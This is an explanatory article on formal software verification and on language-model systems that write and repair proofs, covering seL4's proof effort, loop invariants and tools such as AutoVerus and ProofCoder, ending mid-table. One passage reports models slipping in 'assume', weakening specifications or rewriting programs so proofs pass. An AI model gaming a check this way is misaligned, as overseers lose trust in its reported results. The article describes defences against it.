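# Automated generation and repair of software proofs, and what they can assure in machines that rely on AI

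## What does a machine-checked proof about software establish?

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets a precisely written requirement. Researchers have tried to apply it to operating systems since the 1970s, and some compilers, operating-system kernels and pieces of cryptographic code now have such proofs. A computer checks every step of the proof, but for decades specialists had to write most of it, and the labour limited the method to a small number of programs. Automatic tools, and more recently large language models, have begun to take over writing proofs and repairing those that stop working when the software changes. This raises the question of how much proofs about software can contribute to the safety of machines that act on the physical world and depend partly on machine learning.

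A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and acts on the physical world, such as a drone, a car or an insulin pump. Many of these systems now contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code a programmer wrote line by line.

A small delivery drone might use a neural network, the planner, to turn camera images into a speed command. A few lines of ordinary code, the limiter, then bring the command within an allowed range before it reaches the motors. Speeds are whole numbers of centimetres per second, and the highest allowed speed is a setting called max. The limiter returns 0 if the command is negative, max if it is greater than max, and the unchanged command otherwise.

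### Proving something about the limiter

To prove anything about this code, someone first has to write a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must do. For a single function it usually has two halves. The precondition is what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition is what must be true when it ends. Computer scientists write the two halves around the program, in a notation called a Hoare triple:

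{ max ≥ 0 }  r := limit(command, max)  { 0 ≤ r ≤ max }

This means that if max is at least 0 when the limiter starts, and the limiter finishes, then the result r lies between 0 and max. A program that loops for ever satisfies any triple of this basic kind, because it never reaches an end state in which the postcondition could be false. Termination therefore needs its own argument, which is trivial here because the limiter has no loops.

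The proof goes by cases.

- The command is negative. Then r is 0. Clearly 0 ≤ 0, and 0 ≤ max is the precondition.
- The command is greater than max. Then r is max, which is at most max, and the precondition again gives 0 ≤ max.
- The command is neither negative nor greater than max. Then it already lies between 0 and max, and r is the command.

Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the claim holds for every command the planner could output. The argument does not depend on how the planner works.

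The proof needed the precondition in two of the three cases. If max is −1, the postcondition becomes 0 ≤ r ≤ −1, which no number satisfies, so rewriting the limiter could not help. The caller must ensure that max is never negative. This is an easy mistake to make, since programmers often use −1 to mean "no value set", and with max at −1 a command of 200 would send −1 to the motors. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar real fault in an operating-system kernel. The interrupt controller returned a special value, 0xFF, when no interrupt was active. Most of the code handled this correctly, but one place compared the value with NULL instead.

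The proof also depends on speeds being whole numbers. If they were floating-point numbers, the command could be NaN ("not a number"), which a computer produces for operations such as zero divided by zero. Checking whether NaN is less than or greater than another number always gives false, so code that checked only for negative and too-large commands would pass NaN to the motors. The three-case proof would no longer apply, because its last step assumes that a number neither below 0 nor above max must lie in between.

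A proof establishes only the properties written in the specification. A function that always returns 0 satisfies the same Hoare triple, but a drone running it would never take off. To rule that function out, the specification must also require that r equal the command whenever the command is already in range.

A formal proof is an argument written so that a computer can check it. Each step either is an assumption or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. A program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Checking takes no ingenuity, so the checker can be small, and it makes no difference who or what wrote the proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by one of the developers of a verified compiler, concludes that nobody has to trust a language model that produced a proof, so long as the checker is sound and the specification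 is the right one.

### Proof and testing

A test runs the limiter on one pair of inputs. If the command and max are ordinary 32-bit integers and max is not negative, there are 2⁶³ possible pairs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 290 years. A competent tester would instead try −1, 0, max and max + 1, and for a function this small would probably catch every mistake that matters. Testing becomes less reliable for programs whose parts interfere with one another, because nobody knows which inputs are likely to reveal mistakes.

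seL4, the kernel from the interrupt example, gives some idea of what testing can miss. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, and a team in Sydney proved its C code correct. Before that stage of the proof began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the code. The team found another 144 during the proof. Klein and colleagues say that most of these were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that nobody had updated after a change, and that many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The comparison is a little unfair to testing, since student use is not a systematic test campaign, but these were shallow mistakes in code that people were already running.

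*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) argues that testing rests on assumptions. Testers assume that their inputs resemble the ones the program will meet in use, and they rarely test on the machine that will finally run it. Even very thorough tests of the code's branches miss some faults. For example, if a kernel writes wrong data into the tables that map memory addresses, the program may take the expected path and still go wrong later. Proofs can catch some faults that tests miss, but they have assumptions of their own, for instance that the model of the processor matches the real chip. Engineers use tests to check whether those assumptions hold.

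### Two families of tools

In one family of tools, the programmer writes the specification into the code itself, and software tries to do the rest. Dafny is a programming language built for this, Verus does it for programs in Rust, and SPARK for a subset of Ada. In Dafny the limiter looks like this:

```
method Limit(command: int, max: int) returns (r: int)
  requires max >= 0
  ensures 0 <= r <= max
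{
  if command < 0 { r := 0; }
  else if command > max { r := max; }
  else { r := command; }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. From these lines and the code, the tool derives logical formulas called verification conditions. If they all hold, the program meets its specification. One condition for the limiter amounts to "if max ≥ 0 and command < 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ max". The tool passes the negation of each condition to an SMT solver, a program that automatically checks whether any values satisfy a formula about numbers, arrays and similar data. If no values satisfy the negation, the condition holds. For the limiter, this takes a moment, and the programmer writes no proof.

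Proof assistants, of which Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are the best known, make up the other family. A person or program states a theorem and builds the proof step by step, with commands such as "split on whether the command is negative", while the assistant tracks what remains to be proved. A trusted core called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) checks the result. Proof assistants can handle nearly any statement that mathematicians can express, including a claim that one large program behaves like another, even when a solver could not settle it by itself. However, a person or program has to supply the ideas for the proof.

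No tool can remove that trade-off completely. As *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* recounts, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Solvers work well on restricted kinds of formula, but on others they may run without finding an answer.

In practice the families overlap. Klein and colleagues, in their 2017 survey, list Dafny alongside Isabelle and Coq as a system for interactive proof, reasoning that even a fully automatic prover needs a good deal of help from its user. The seL4 project uses both kinds of tool. Its main proofs are in Isabelle, but a later result connecting the C code to the compiled machine code relies partly on SMT solvers.

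### What the seL4 proof cost

seL4 is the standard example of what a proof of this size used to take, and its figures turn up in many versions.

The team described the kernel at three levels. At the top, an abstract specification defines what each operation does but not how the kernel does it. For example, when the kernel has to choose which thread (strand of a program) runs next, the abstract specification allows any thread that is ready to run, or an idle one. Below it, an executable specification sets a particular method, with priorities and queues. The C code is at the bottom. The team proved in Isabelle that each lower level refines the one above, which means that it never does anything the upper one would not allow. The C code can therefore do only what the abstract specification permits, whatever programs run on top of the kernel, including malicious ones. The team also proved that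 every call to the kernel finishes. In 2009 the proof still assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct.

Klein and colleagues estimate that the proof took about 20 person-years. Roughly 9 of these went into tools, libraries and methods that later projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so the proof took about nine times as much labour as the program. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives a total of 20.5 because it adds half a person-year for the two specifications. The 25 person-years in *Proof Statistics*, Trustworthy Systems' own summary page for the project, include the design and writing of the kernel.

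Accounts of the proof's length range from 100,000 to 200,000 lines. The breakdown in the 2009 paper accounts for most of the spread. The step from the abstract to the executable specification took 110,000 lines of Isabelle script, and the step from there to the C code took 55,000. Together these steps make up the argument about this particular kernel, and their total of 165,000 lines agrees with the "more than 150,000" in *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009). The framework, the libraries and some automatically generated proofs bring the total for everything the original proof needed to 200,000. A figure near 100,000 can only refer to the first step.

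The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, which people often round up to 10,000. The proof covered about 7,500 lines of the C because it left out the start-up code. Newer proof totals are much larger because the team went on to prove more. The total was 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications in the 2014 article, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the present total at well over a million. He also pairs 11 person-years with 200,000 lines for the original proof, but that line count includes frameworks that the effort figure leaves out.

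The proof took so long mainly because the team had to establish invariants, statements that must stay true as the kernel runs. One might be that every backward link in a certain list points to the right element. The proof has to show that no code in the kernel breaks this, including code that has nothing to do with the list, because in C a stray write from anywhere in the kernel could corrupt it. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another, and this took about 80% of the effort in the first step. Heiser adds that effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

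That rules out much software. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, ten million lines would take more than 12,000 person-years, and this estimate doesn't account for the quadratic growth.

The proof looks less expensive when compared with other ways of getting high assurance. The 2014 article puts the kernel and its proof together at $362 per line. The industry's rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. (The 2009 paper misprints this as $10,000, which the later article corrects.) The team also forecast that a similar kernel would need only 6 person-years of proof with the tools already in place. Klein and colleagues put the cost of verification at about five times that of good ordinary engineering.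 All of these comparisons come from the people who did the work, and the industry figure is only a rule of thumb. Even Heiser, a member of the team, says that so much effort makes sense only for something as widely reusable as a kernel. Control software written for one model of drone and revised every few weeks is not reusable in that way.

### The limiter, the planner and the drone

Suppose cost were no longer a problem and every line of ordinary code in the drone had a proof. We would then know that the code meets its specifications. That code could include the program that runs the neural network, since matrix multiplication is well defined and someone can prove that a program does it correctly.

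Whether the planner is correct is a separate question. Its behaviour comes from millions of trained numbers, and flawless arithmetic on badly trained numbers still gives a bad command. If the planner outputs 300 centimetres per second towards a brick wall and max is 500, the limiter passes the command along, as its specification requires. Specifying what the planner should do is also much harder. A person understands "Do not fly towards obstacles", but the planner's input is an array of pixel values, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the arrays that show an obstacle.

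Whether the whole drone is safe also depends on physics. At 500 centimetres per second, with brakes that slow it by 250 centimetres per second every second, the drone needs 5 metres to stop. If its camera can detect a wall only from 4 metres away, the drone will hit the wall because max was set too high, even if the limiter is proved and the planner orders full braking as soon as the wall comes into view. A drone with an erratic planner, on the other hand, might be safe if the ordinary code around the planner could always stop the aircraft in time, and a kernel such as seL4 could keep a fault in the planner's software from corrupting that code. But to prove that the drone always stops in time, the specification would have to include the brakes, the wind and the range of the camera.

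## How can a tool find a proof by itself?

Dafny proved the limiter without help because the limiter has only three paths to check. A loop can run any number of times, so no tool can list all its paths. To prove anything about a loop, the tool needs one more statement, which for a long time a person had to think of.

### A loop and its invariant

Suppose the drone stores n speed readings during a flight, and its software has to find the largest. In Dafny the program could look like this:

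```
method Largest(v: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires v.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < v.Length ==> v[k] <= m
{
  m := v[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < v.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= v.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> v[k] <= m
  {
    if v[i] > m { m := v[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here m is the largest reading found so far, and i is the position of the next reading to examine. Positions start at 0, so the last reading is v[n − 1]. The postcondition says that m is at least as large as every reading. (A complete specification would also require m to be one of the readings, since otherwise a program could return the largest reading plus one. The example leaves that half out to keep the formulas short.)

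The two lines that begin with "invariant" form the loop invariant I(m, i), a statement that is true before and after every pass of the loop. It means that i lies between 1 and n and that m is at least as large as every reading seen so far (v[k] ≤ m for every k from 0 to i − 1).

The tool derives its verification conditions by working backwards through the code. For an assignment the rule is substitution: a claim holds after x := e if the same claim, with e written in place of x, holds before it. At the end of a pass, I(m, i) must be true again. The last command of the pass is i := i + 1, so just before it I(m, i + 1) must be true. Before that comes the "if", which gives one requirement per branch: I(v[i], i + 1) when v[i] > m, and I(m, i + 1) otherwise. Computer scientists call the result a weakest precondition, the least that must be true before the pass for the invariant to be true after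 it. Three conditions then cover the whole loop:

- Start: if n ≥ 1, then I(v[0], 1).
- Preservation: if I(m, i) and i < n, then I(v[i], i + 1) when v[i] > m, and I(m, i + 1) otherwise.
- Exit: if I(m, i) and i ≥ n, then v[k] ≤ m for every k from 0 to n − 1.

All three hold. At the start, the only reading seen is v[0], and m equals it. For preservation, if v[i] > m, the new m is v[i], which is larger than the old m and so larger than every earlier reading. If v[i] ≤ m, m stays the same and is at least as large as the new reading. At the exit, i has reached n, so every reading has been seen. Start and preservation together show, by mathematical induction, that the invariant holds after any number of passes. Dafny also checks that v[i] never refers to a position beyond the end of the list and that the loop stops, which it must because n − i shrinks on every pass.

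These formulas contain no loops. They use whole numbers, comparisons and a list, so the solver can check them the same way as the limiter's conditions.

But the solver only checks the invariant that it receives. Other candidates look reasonable and fail:

| Proposed invariant | Start | Preservation | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| m is at least v[0] | holds | holds | fails |
| m is at least every reading in the list | fails | holds | holds |
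| m equals v[0] | holds | fails | fails |
| m is at least every reading seen so far | holds | holds | holds |

The candidate in the top row is true throughout the run, but it is too weak to imply the postcondition. The one below it is the postcondition itself, which is usually false at the beginning. Finding a statement that passes all three tests takes some understanding of what the loop is for, and no algorithm can do it for every program. This example is easy because the right invariant is the postcondition with n replaced by i.

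### Having a language model write the invariant

In *AutoVerus*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a language model, GPT-4o, to write proofs for Rust programs. A person supplies a function and its specification. The tool adds loop invariants and, where these aren't enough for the solver, assertions (intermediate facts that guide it) and small lemmas. Verus then checks the result. When the team began, fewer than ten projects on GitHub used Verus, far too few to train a model on. The team interviewed some of Verus's developers about how they write proofs and put the answers into the prompts.

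The tool works in three phases. It first has the model write five versions of the invariants. It discards versions that do not compile or that alter the program, ranks the rest by how much of the program Verus can verify, and tries merging them. In one task, one version lacked an upper bound on a number N, so Verus could not rule out an overflow. Another lacked the length of an array, so Verus could not rule out an access beyond the array's end. The merged version included both and passed.

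If no version passes, AutoVerus uses four more prompts to check for common omissions, such as a loop invariant that doesn't repeat a necessary bound from the precondition. It then starts debugging. Verus reports separately whether an invariant fails before the loop, fails at the end of a pass, or leaves the postcondition unproved, and AutoVerus has a prompt with expert advice for each of these errors and several others. AutoVerus picks one error, prompts for a repair, and runs Verus again. It does this up to ten times.

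The proof for a program that lists Fibonacci numbers took several rounds. Verus could not rule out an overflow when the program added two numbers of the sequence. The precondition required only that the nth number fit into 32 bits, so the proof also needed the fact that earlier numbers are no larger. The model wrote a lemma stating that the sequence never decreases, used it in the loop, and then repaired the lemma's proof over further rounds.

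AutoVerus proved 137 of 150 tasks. Prompting GPT-4o directly solved 67, even though Yang and colleagues gave that method more time, more calls to the model, and a prompt that contained the answers to four of the tasks. More than half of the tasks took AutoVerus under 30 seconds or three calls. The tasks are small programs, mostly translated from other collections of exercises, and the tool handles one function at a time. The team also tried to extract tasks from large systems written with Verus, but gave up because the functions depended on too much surrounding code.

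### Proof states, tactics and Sledgehammer

The seL4 team worked mainly in a proof assistant. A proof assistant holds a proof state, made up of the goals still to prove and the assumptions and definitions available for proving them. A tactic is a command that changes this state. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) represents a proof as a chain s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ, where s₀ contains the theorem, each arrow is a tactic, and sₙ has no goals left.

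In the loop's preservation condition, for example, the goal in the branch where v[i] > m is v[k] ≤ v[i] for every k up to i. One tactic fixes an arbitrary k. Another splits the goal into two smaller goals, one for k < i and one for k = i. The first follows from the invariant and a little arithmetic, and the second is trivial. Tactics can also apply lemmas, which are separately proved statements that later proofs can use as single steps.

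To find a proof, a program has to search a tree of possible steps. Every state allows many tactics, many tactics take lemmas as arguments, and a project like seL4 has tens of thousands of lemmas. A step that the proof assistant accepts can still leave goals that are harder than the one it replaced, so the program can't choose steps by acceptance alone.

Isabelle has long had a tool called Sledgehammer that does part of this search. It first filters the available facts, since thousands would overwhelm the provers it calls. It then translates the goal and the selected facts into a simpler logic and passes them to several automatic provers outside Isabelle. The proofs these provers print are hard to interpret and often ambiguous, so, according to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), the developers decided to extract only the list of facts that a proof used. Isabelle then looks for its own proof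 from that short list, usually with a built-in prover called metis, and its kernel checks every step. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) points out that this means nobody has to trust Sledgehammer or the outside provers.

Sledgehammer is good at short proofs, but *HybridProver* (2025) notes that it is weak at induction. For longer proofs, users do better if they first write down intermediate goals and let Sledgehammer prove each one. The systems below try to automate the work that Sledgehammer leaves to people.

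### Searching for seL4's proofs

In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) began by giving a theorem from seL4 to two large general models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The human proof takes three steps and uses wp, an Isabelle tactic that computes weakest preconditions with the help of lemmas about kernel operations. Both models recognised the setting but misused wp and cited lemmas that do not exist. Several rounds of error messages did not help.

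The team therefore trained two models to predict one proof step at a time. They replayed existing seL4 proofs in Isabelle and recorded the proof state before each step. About 26,000 theorems yielded 181,887 training pairs, each containing a proof state and the step a person had chosen there. The larger model has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A search program then uses this model as follows.

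1. The program takes up to five of the most promising proof states and asks the model for 128 possible next steps from each. Isabelle tries them.
2. Fixed rules mend steps that Isabelle rejects. If a tactic does not apply, the program keeps the lemmas named in the step and combines them with a dozen or so common tactics. If the step names a lemma that does not exist, the program substitutes real ones with the most similar spelling.
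3. Two counterexample finders test the new states. QuickCheck tries random values, and Nitpick searches small finite models. If a goal has a counterexample, no continuation can prove it, so the program drops that state. It also drops duplicates.
4. The program ranks the surviving states and returns to step 1 with the best ones, wherever in the tree they are. This is known as best-first search.
5. If the search uses up its budget, Sledgehammer gets the 16 best states and tries to finish the proof from there.

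The program ranks each state using the probabilities that the model assigned to the steps leading to it. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and divides by the number of steps. Every logarithm is negative or zero, so without the division longer proofs would nearly always rank below shorter ones.

Pruning removed about three quarters of the 8,445 steps that the model proposed for one theorem about adding signed machine numbers. Of these steps, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and 52.3% of the remaining states had counterexamples.

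He and colleagues tested the system on about 3,000 held-out theorems from FVEL, a benchmark made from seL4's own theorems. It proved 2,167, or 77.6% of those that were still valid, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. (The paper's failure analysis counts 692 unsolved theorems, which would put the system's rate at 75.8%.) Most of the held-out theorems were a random sample of the project, so the training data may have included close relatives of them. The system proved 69.8% of a separate group of 852 theorems, which came from parts of seL4 that were not in the training data.

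The system mostly solved theorems with short human proofs. It solved about a fifth of the 393 theorems whose human proofs run to more than ten lines, and the human proofs of all the theorems it solved make up only 36.2% of the proof lines in the test. The system was also given each theorem's statement and the lemmas that came before it. seL4's engineers had already found the invariants and divided the argument into manageable pieces, so this benchmark leaves out much of what made the original proof laborious.

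To see which parts of the system mattered, the team compared several set-ups on 200 of the theorems:

| Set-up | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, a large general model, alone | 5.5% |
| The same with tree search | 12.5% |
| The same with tree search and retrieval of similar steps and relevant lemmas | 33.0% |
| The same with Sledgehammer added | 52.0% |
| The full system with its own small trained model | 70.0% |

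Training made the largest difference for the small models. With tree search but no Sledgehammer, they proved almost no theorems before training and nearly 60% after it. The repair rules helped most where the model did badly. On 77 theorems, the model's own suggestions contained no valid step, but repaired steps led to proofs of about a quarter of these theorems. The counterexample finders saved time but did not directly raise the success rate.

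The paper also claims a 71.1% cut in the effort that experts spend on writing proofs, but no expert took part in that test. The team gave the system the first part of each human proof, in varying proportions, and recorded how much it needed before it could finish. Completing a ten-line proof after seeing three lines counted as a 70% saving. The number of lines is a poor measure of time, since an engineer may spend a day finding the right opening and then type the rest in minutes. A correct opening is also more helpful than the partly wrong attempt an engineer would actually have. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the main result. If 77.6% of theorems need no human lines, the average saving per theorem should be at least 77.6%, so the simulation presumably used other settings or weights. I would be wary of planning a project around the 71.1% figure.

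Another system for seL4, AutoReal, has a success rate of 51.67%, but the gap between this and the 77.6% for He and colleagues' program does not show which method is better, because the theorems, inputs and amount of search were different. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, tested AutoReal on 660 theorems from the files that the seL4 project designates as important. Its model also has 7 billion parameters, but it writes a whole proof in one go, without using Isabelle along the way, and receives the definitions and lemmas relevant to the theorem as part of its input. He and colleagues' program can try hundreds of steps in each round and call Sledgehammer at the end. Success rates can also depend heavily on the choice of test. Zhang and colleagues cite a rate of 27.06% for an older system, Selene, on 340 selected theorems, while the same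 approach, with a slightly different model, reached 5.6% in He and colleagues' test.

### Inventing the lemmas

In the seL4 tests, people chose the lemmas. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose lemmas too, for programs in Lean. Given a goal G, the model proposes lemmas L₁, …, Lₖ and a proof that they imply G. Lean checks that proof before the lemmas themselves are proved.

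This check alone would let nonsense through, because a false statement implies everything. A model could "reduce" any goal to the lemma 0 = 1. So the program also tests each lemma on random inputs and rejects the whole proposal if one fails. The survivors get a score for how much simpler they make the problem. The measure of difficulty, d, counts the logical and program operators in a statement. The score is roughly

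1 − (d of the hardest lemma) / (d of G),

and never less than 0. (The exact formula replaces the maximum with a smoothed version that also takes some account of the other lemmas.) One example is a function that finds the only element of a list that occurs once. Its goal has d = 18. Two lemmas, one about the unique element and one about all the others, have d = 7 and d = 8, so the score is a little under 1 − 8/18, or 0.56.

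The program keeps splitting the hardest open goal until its budget runs out or it has 32 open lemmas. Then it tries to prove each lemma, feeding Lean's error messages back to the model. Counting operators is a crude way to measure difficulty, since a short statement can be very hard to prove. But on one benchmark, the score separated the tasks the system later solved from the rest quite well.

The system, which uses a model of 8 billion parameters, proved 62.0% of 427 tasks, while the strongest rival proved 23.8%. Li and colleagues caution that they did not give every system the same amount of computation, and their method runs a long search where most rivals made independent attempts. The comparison within their own framework is more informative. On the 189 tasks of the Verina benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash solved 19.6% when it wrote whole proofs and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro first split the goals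 into lemmas. The team's trained model solved 68.8% when it did both jobs. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, added only one to three percentage points. So most of the gain came from splitting the goals, which a general model could already do fairly well.

The finished proofs average between 8 and 17 lemmas and run to about 150 lines. That is long for textbook-sized functions, which suggests why larger programs are still difficult.

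### Letting the model choose its next action

In all of these systems, a fixed program controls when the search calls the model, looks up lemmas or goes back. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoRocq, a system for the proof assistant Rocq that gives the model some of that control. At each step, the model either outputs a tactic or queries Rocq, for instance for all known lemmas that match a pattern containing an absolute value. It also receives the tree of goals so far. In one proof, 48 of 59 attempted tactics failed, but the system still finished in under three minutes.

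To test AutoRocq on software, the team used the tool Frama-C to generate verification conditions from 131 C programs, which came from a verification competition and averaged 43 lines each. AutoRocq, running on GPT-4.1, proved 30.9% of the 641 resulting lemmas. It proved 48.0% of 1,717 mostly mathematical lemmas, which tend to be much simpler. In a case study on Linux kernel code, it proved 12 lemmas, while other tools proved between 2 and 10.

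*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further by having a model edit the proof as a file, much as a coding assistant edits a program. The model can inspect the proof state at any earlier line, query Rocq, read the source file, or replace everything after a chosen line. Before each action, it writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try next.

One of their examples is a preservation condition similar to the one for the drone's readings. The invariant covers positions below i, but the goal concerns a position that is at most i. ProofCoder first applied the invariant directly. Rocq then required a proof that the position was strictly below i, which was not available. The model then split the goal into the cases "below i" and "equal to i", and proved both after one more small correction. AutoRocq found the same split, but in the second case it did not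 use an assumption that was almost exactly what it needed, and it ran out of budget.

Afonso and colleagues compared the systems on the 200 of the 641 lemmas with the most terms. With the same recent model, gpt-6-sol, ProofCoder proved 60% and AutoRocq 47%, and ProofCoder cost about half as much, at roughly 8 cents per lemma. On 80 lemmas from the Linux kernel, the rates were 60% and 47.5%. It is less clear how much of this difference is due to the freedom to choose tools. AutoRocq had proved only 35% of the 200 lemmas with GPT-4.1, so the newer model improved results about as much as the new design did. Copra, an older system with a fixed search loop, had proved 71 of the 200 with GPT-4.1, one more than AutoRocq.

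The ablations, in which the team removed one feature at a time, suggest that keeping the part of a failed proof that worked helped most. When every error forced the system to restart the proof, it solved 81 of the 200 lemmas instead of 120, and half as many of the Linux ones. Removing the notes between actions reduced the total only to 113, though each lemma then cost about 55% more. Whether the model wrote one tactic at a time or a whole proof at once made almost no difference.

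### Rejected proofs and missing proofs

Models in these systems are wrong most of the time. In one of their test sets, He and colleagues logged 7.77 million attempted steps on theorems their system failed to prove. Isabelle rejected about 70% of these steps with an error, and about three in five of those errors were references to things that do not exist. A rejected step only uses some computing time, though invented references on that scale would be alarming in an ordinary program, because the step never becomes part of a proof.

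The same holds for invariants. Nobody has to trust the model that proposed "m is at least every reading seen so far", or even read the proposal, because a wrong invariant either fails at least one of the three conditions or has no effect on whether the postcondition is true. Tu and colleagues relied on this when they had a model write the invariants for their C programs. They only tested these invariants, but AutoRocq then had to prove the conditions for start and preservation, along with other lemmas.

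This arrangement works only if the generator cannot change what has to be proved. Verus has a command, assume, that makes it accept a statement without proof, and Rocq, Isabelle and Lean have similar placeholders. Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes used assume, weakened the specification or rewrote the program. When asked to prove a loop that treated its first pass separately, GPT-4 tended to replace it with a simpler loop. AutoVerus compares every candidate with the original and discards any that differ in code or specification. ProofCoder's tools prevent the model from changing the theorem, and Li and colleagues accept only proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The amount of checking code that has to be sound also varies between tools. Isabelle and Rocq rely mainly on their small kernels, while Verus relies on its SMT solver, a much larger program.

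A missing proof is harder to interpret than a rejected one. The system built by He and colleagues failed to prove 692 theorems about the seL4 kernel, but these failures are not evidence against the kernel, because people had already proved the original theorems. Usually the search ran out of budget after making some progress. In at least 23 cases, the goal seems to have been unprovable as posed, probably because the benchmark's makers lost an assumption when they extracted the theorem from its surroundings.

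A weak invariant can have the same effect. One of Yang and colleagues' examples counts the digits in a text. Its invariant has to state that the count is never larger than the number of characters read. Without that, the invariant doesn't rule out a pass through the loop that begins with the count already at the largest number the machine can store. Verus then reports a possible overflow, even though the program never reaches that state.

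To show that something is really wrong, a tool needs a counterexample to the specification itself, which is an input that meets the precondition but produces a result that violates the postcondition. Random testing found counterexamples for 47 of the 427 tasks that Li and colleagues used, so no prover could have solved those. Their system proved about 70% of the rest. Even a counterexample only shows that the program and the specification disagree, and the mistake may be in the specification. For example, the limiter's specification would be wrong if it lacked the precondition max ≥ 0.

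## How much software has been proved with AI doing most of the work?

When He and colleagues' program proved theorems about seL4, people had already written the code, the specification and the lemmas. Researchers now also test whether models can write both a program and its proof from a specification alone. Models can do this for most small functions and some small libraries. They have proved larger programs when the code already existed. In 2026, two researchers had language models write the proof of a complete operating-system kernel, which took 102 days.

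### Single functions

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tests several models on 423 Lean specifications for data structures, small algorithms and arithmetic on the very large numbers used in cryptography. For each task, the model fills in the missing code and proof in a file. Lean checks the result, and a filter rejects answers that contain a new axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof.

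Yao first used the procedure from the benchmark that supplied the tasks. The model had five attempts at each task, and before each retry it received its last failed answer and Lean's error messages. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks this way. Yao then let the model reason before answering, refer to the whole conversation, and search Lean's mathematical library for lemmas. With ten calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3%, and with fifty it solved 95.0%.

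| Calls per task | Large-number arithmetic (62 tasks) | Tasks translated from Verus (172) | Verina (189) | All (423) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| 20 | 32.3% | 89.5% | 86.2% | 79.7% |
| 30 | 67.7% | 94.8% | 92.1% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 87.1% | 96.5% | 96.3% | 95.0% |

The arithmetic column shows an odd jump between twenty and thirty calls. Yao suspects that the model sticks with its first strategy for a long time and succeeds only after dropping it. To make the model change strategy sooner, Yao had a parent model start several helpers with different advice, but this solved only 67.8% of all tasks within the same fifty calls. A later design, which could continue any helper's full conversation, solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks with fewer tokens, though a single long attempt still did better on the hardest tasks.

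The proofs are cheap to produce: Yao's ten-call run cost about $65 for all 423 tasks, or 15 cents each. This figure uses list prices and assumes that rereading the earlier conversation is free. The fifty-call run used about twice as many tokens. Smaller models cost less but do much worse. With fifty calls, GPT-5.4-mini solved 57.0% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 24.6%.

These scores mean less if the specifications are wrong. Language models translated two of the three groups of tasks into Lean from other verification languages, and curated collections contain mistakes too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit of Verina and CLEVER, another collection of small Lean tasks. The auditors ran three provers: Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), Numina-Lean-Agent (Claude Code with more Lean tools), and Aristotle (a separate system). Together, the provers found 17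 faulty entries in CLEVER and 6 in Verina. Nine of the 23 had the wrong logic in the specification, six had bugs in the code, five lacked a precondition, and three were off by one or wrong at a boundary.

Aristotle finds such faults because it also tries to prove the negation of its goal. Claude Code reported them in its replies, sometimes adding a corrected statement and a proof that nobody had requested. When the auditors later gave Claude Code the plain-language descriptions and the failed attempts, it proposed corrections for all 23 entries. Numina-Lean-Agent then proved 20 of the corrected statements, Aristotle proved 12, and Claude Code with a Lean add-on proved 11.

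GPT-5.4 left seven Verina tasks unsolved in Yao's test, about as many as the audit found faulty. These may not be the same tasks, but when a score is this high, errors in the benchmark can account for much of the gap to 100%. Errors can also raise a score, because a model can get credit for writing a program and proving that it meets a wrong specification.

### Whole repositories

Functions in a larger program depend on one another, so a change to one can invalidate the proofs of several others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects with several modules each, 13 derived from projects in Dafny, Verus or Coq and 30 from widely used Python libraries. Together the projects have 743 interfaces, each giving a function's name and type, and 2,705 specifications. One specification for a bank ledger requires that a newly created account have a balance of zero.

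Each specification is a statement S(p) about an arbitrary implementation p of the whole project. In proof-only mode, the agent receives a reference implementation c and has to prove S(c) for every specification. In code-and-proof mode, it writes its own implementation p and proves S(p) for every specification. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves all its specifications, because the program may violate any that remain unproved. The agents had 90 minutes per project.

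| Agent | Solved, code-and-proof | Solved, proof-only |
|---|---|---|
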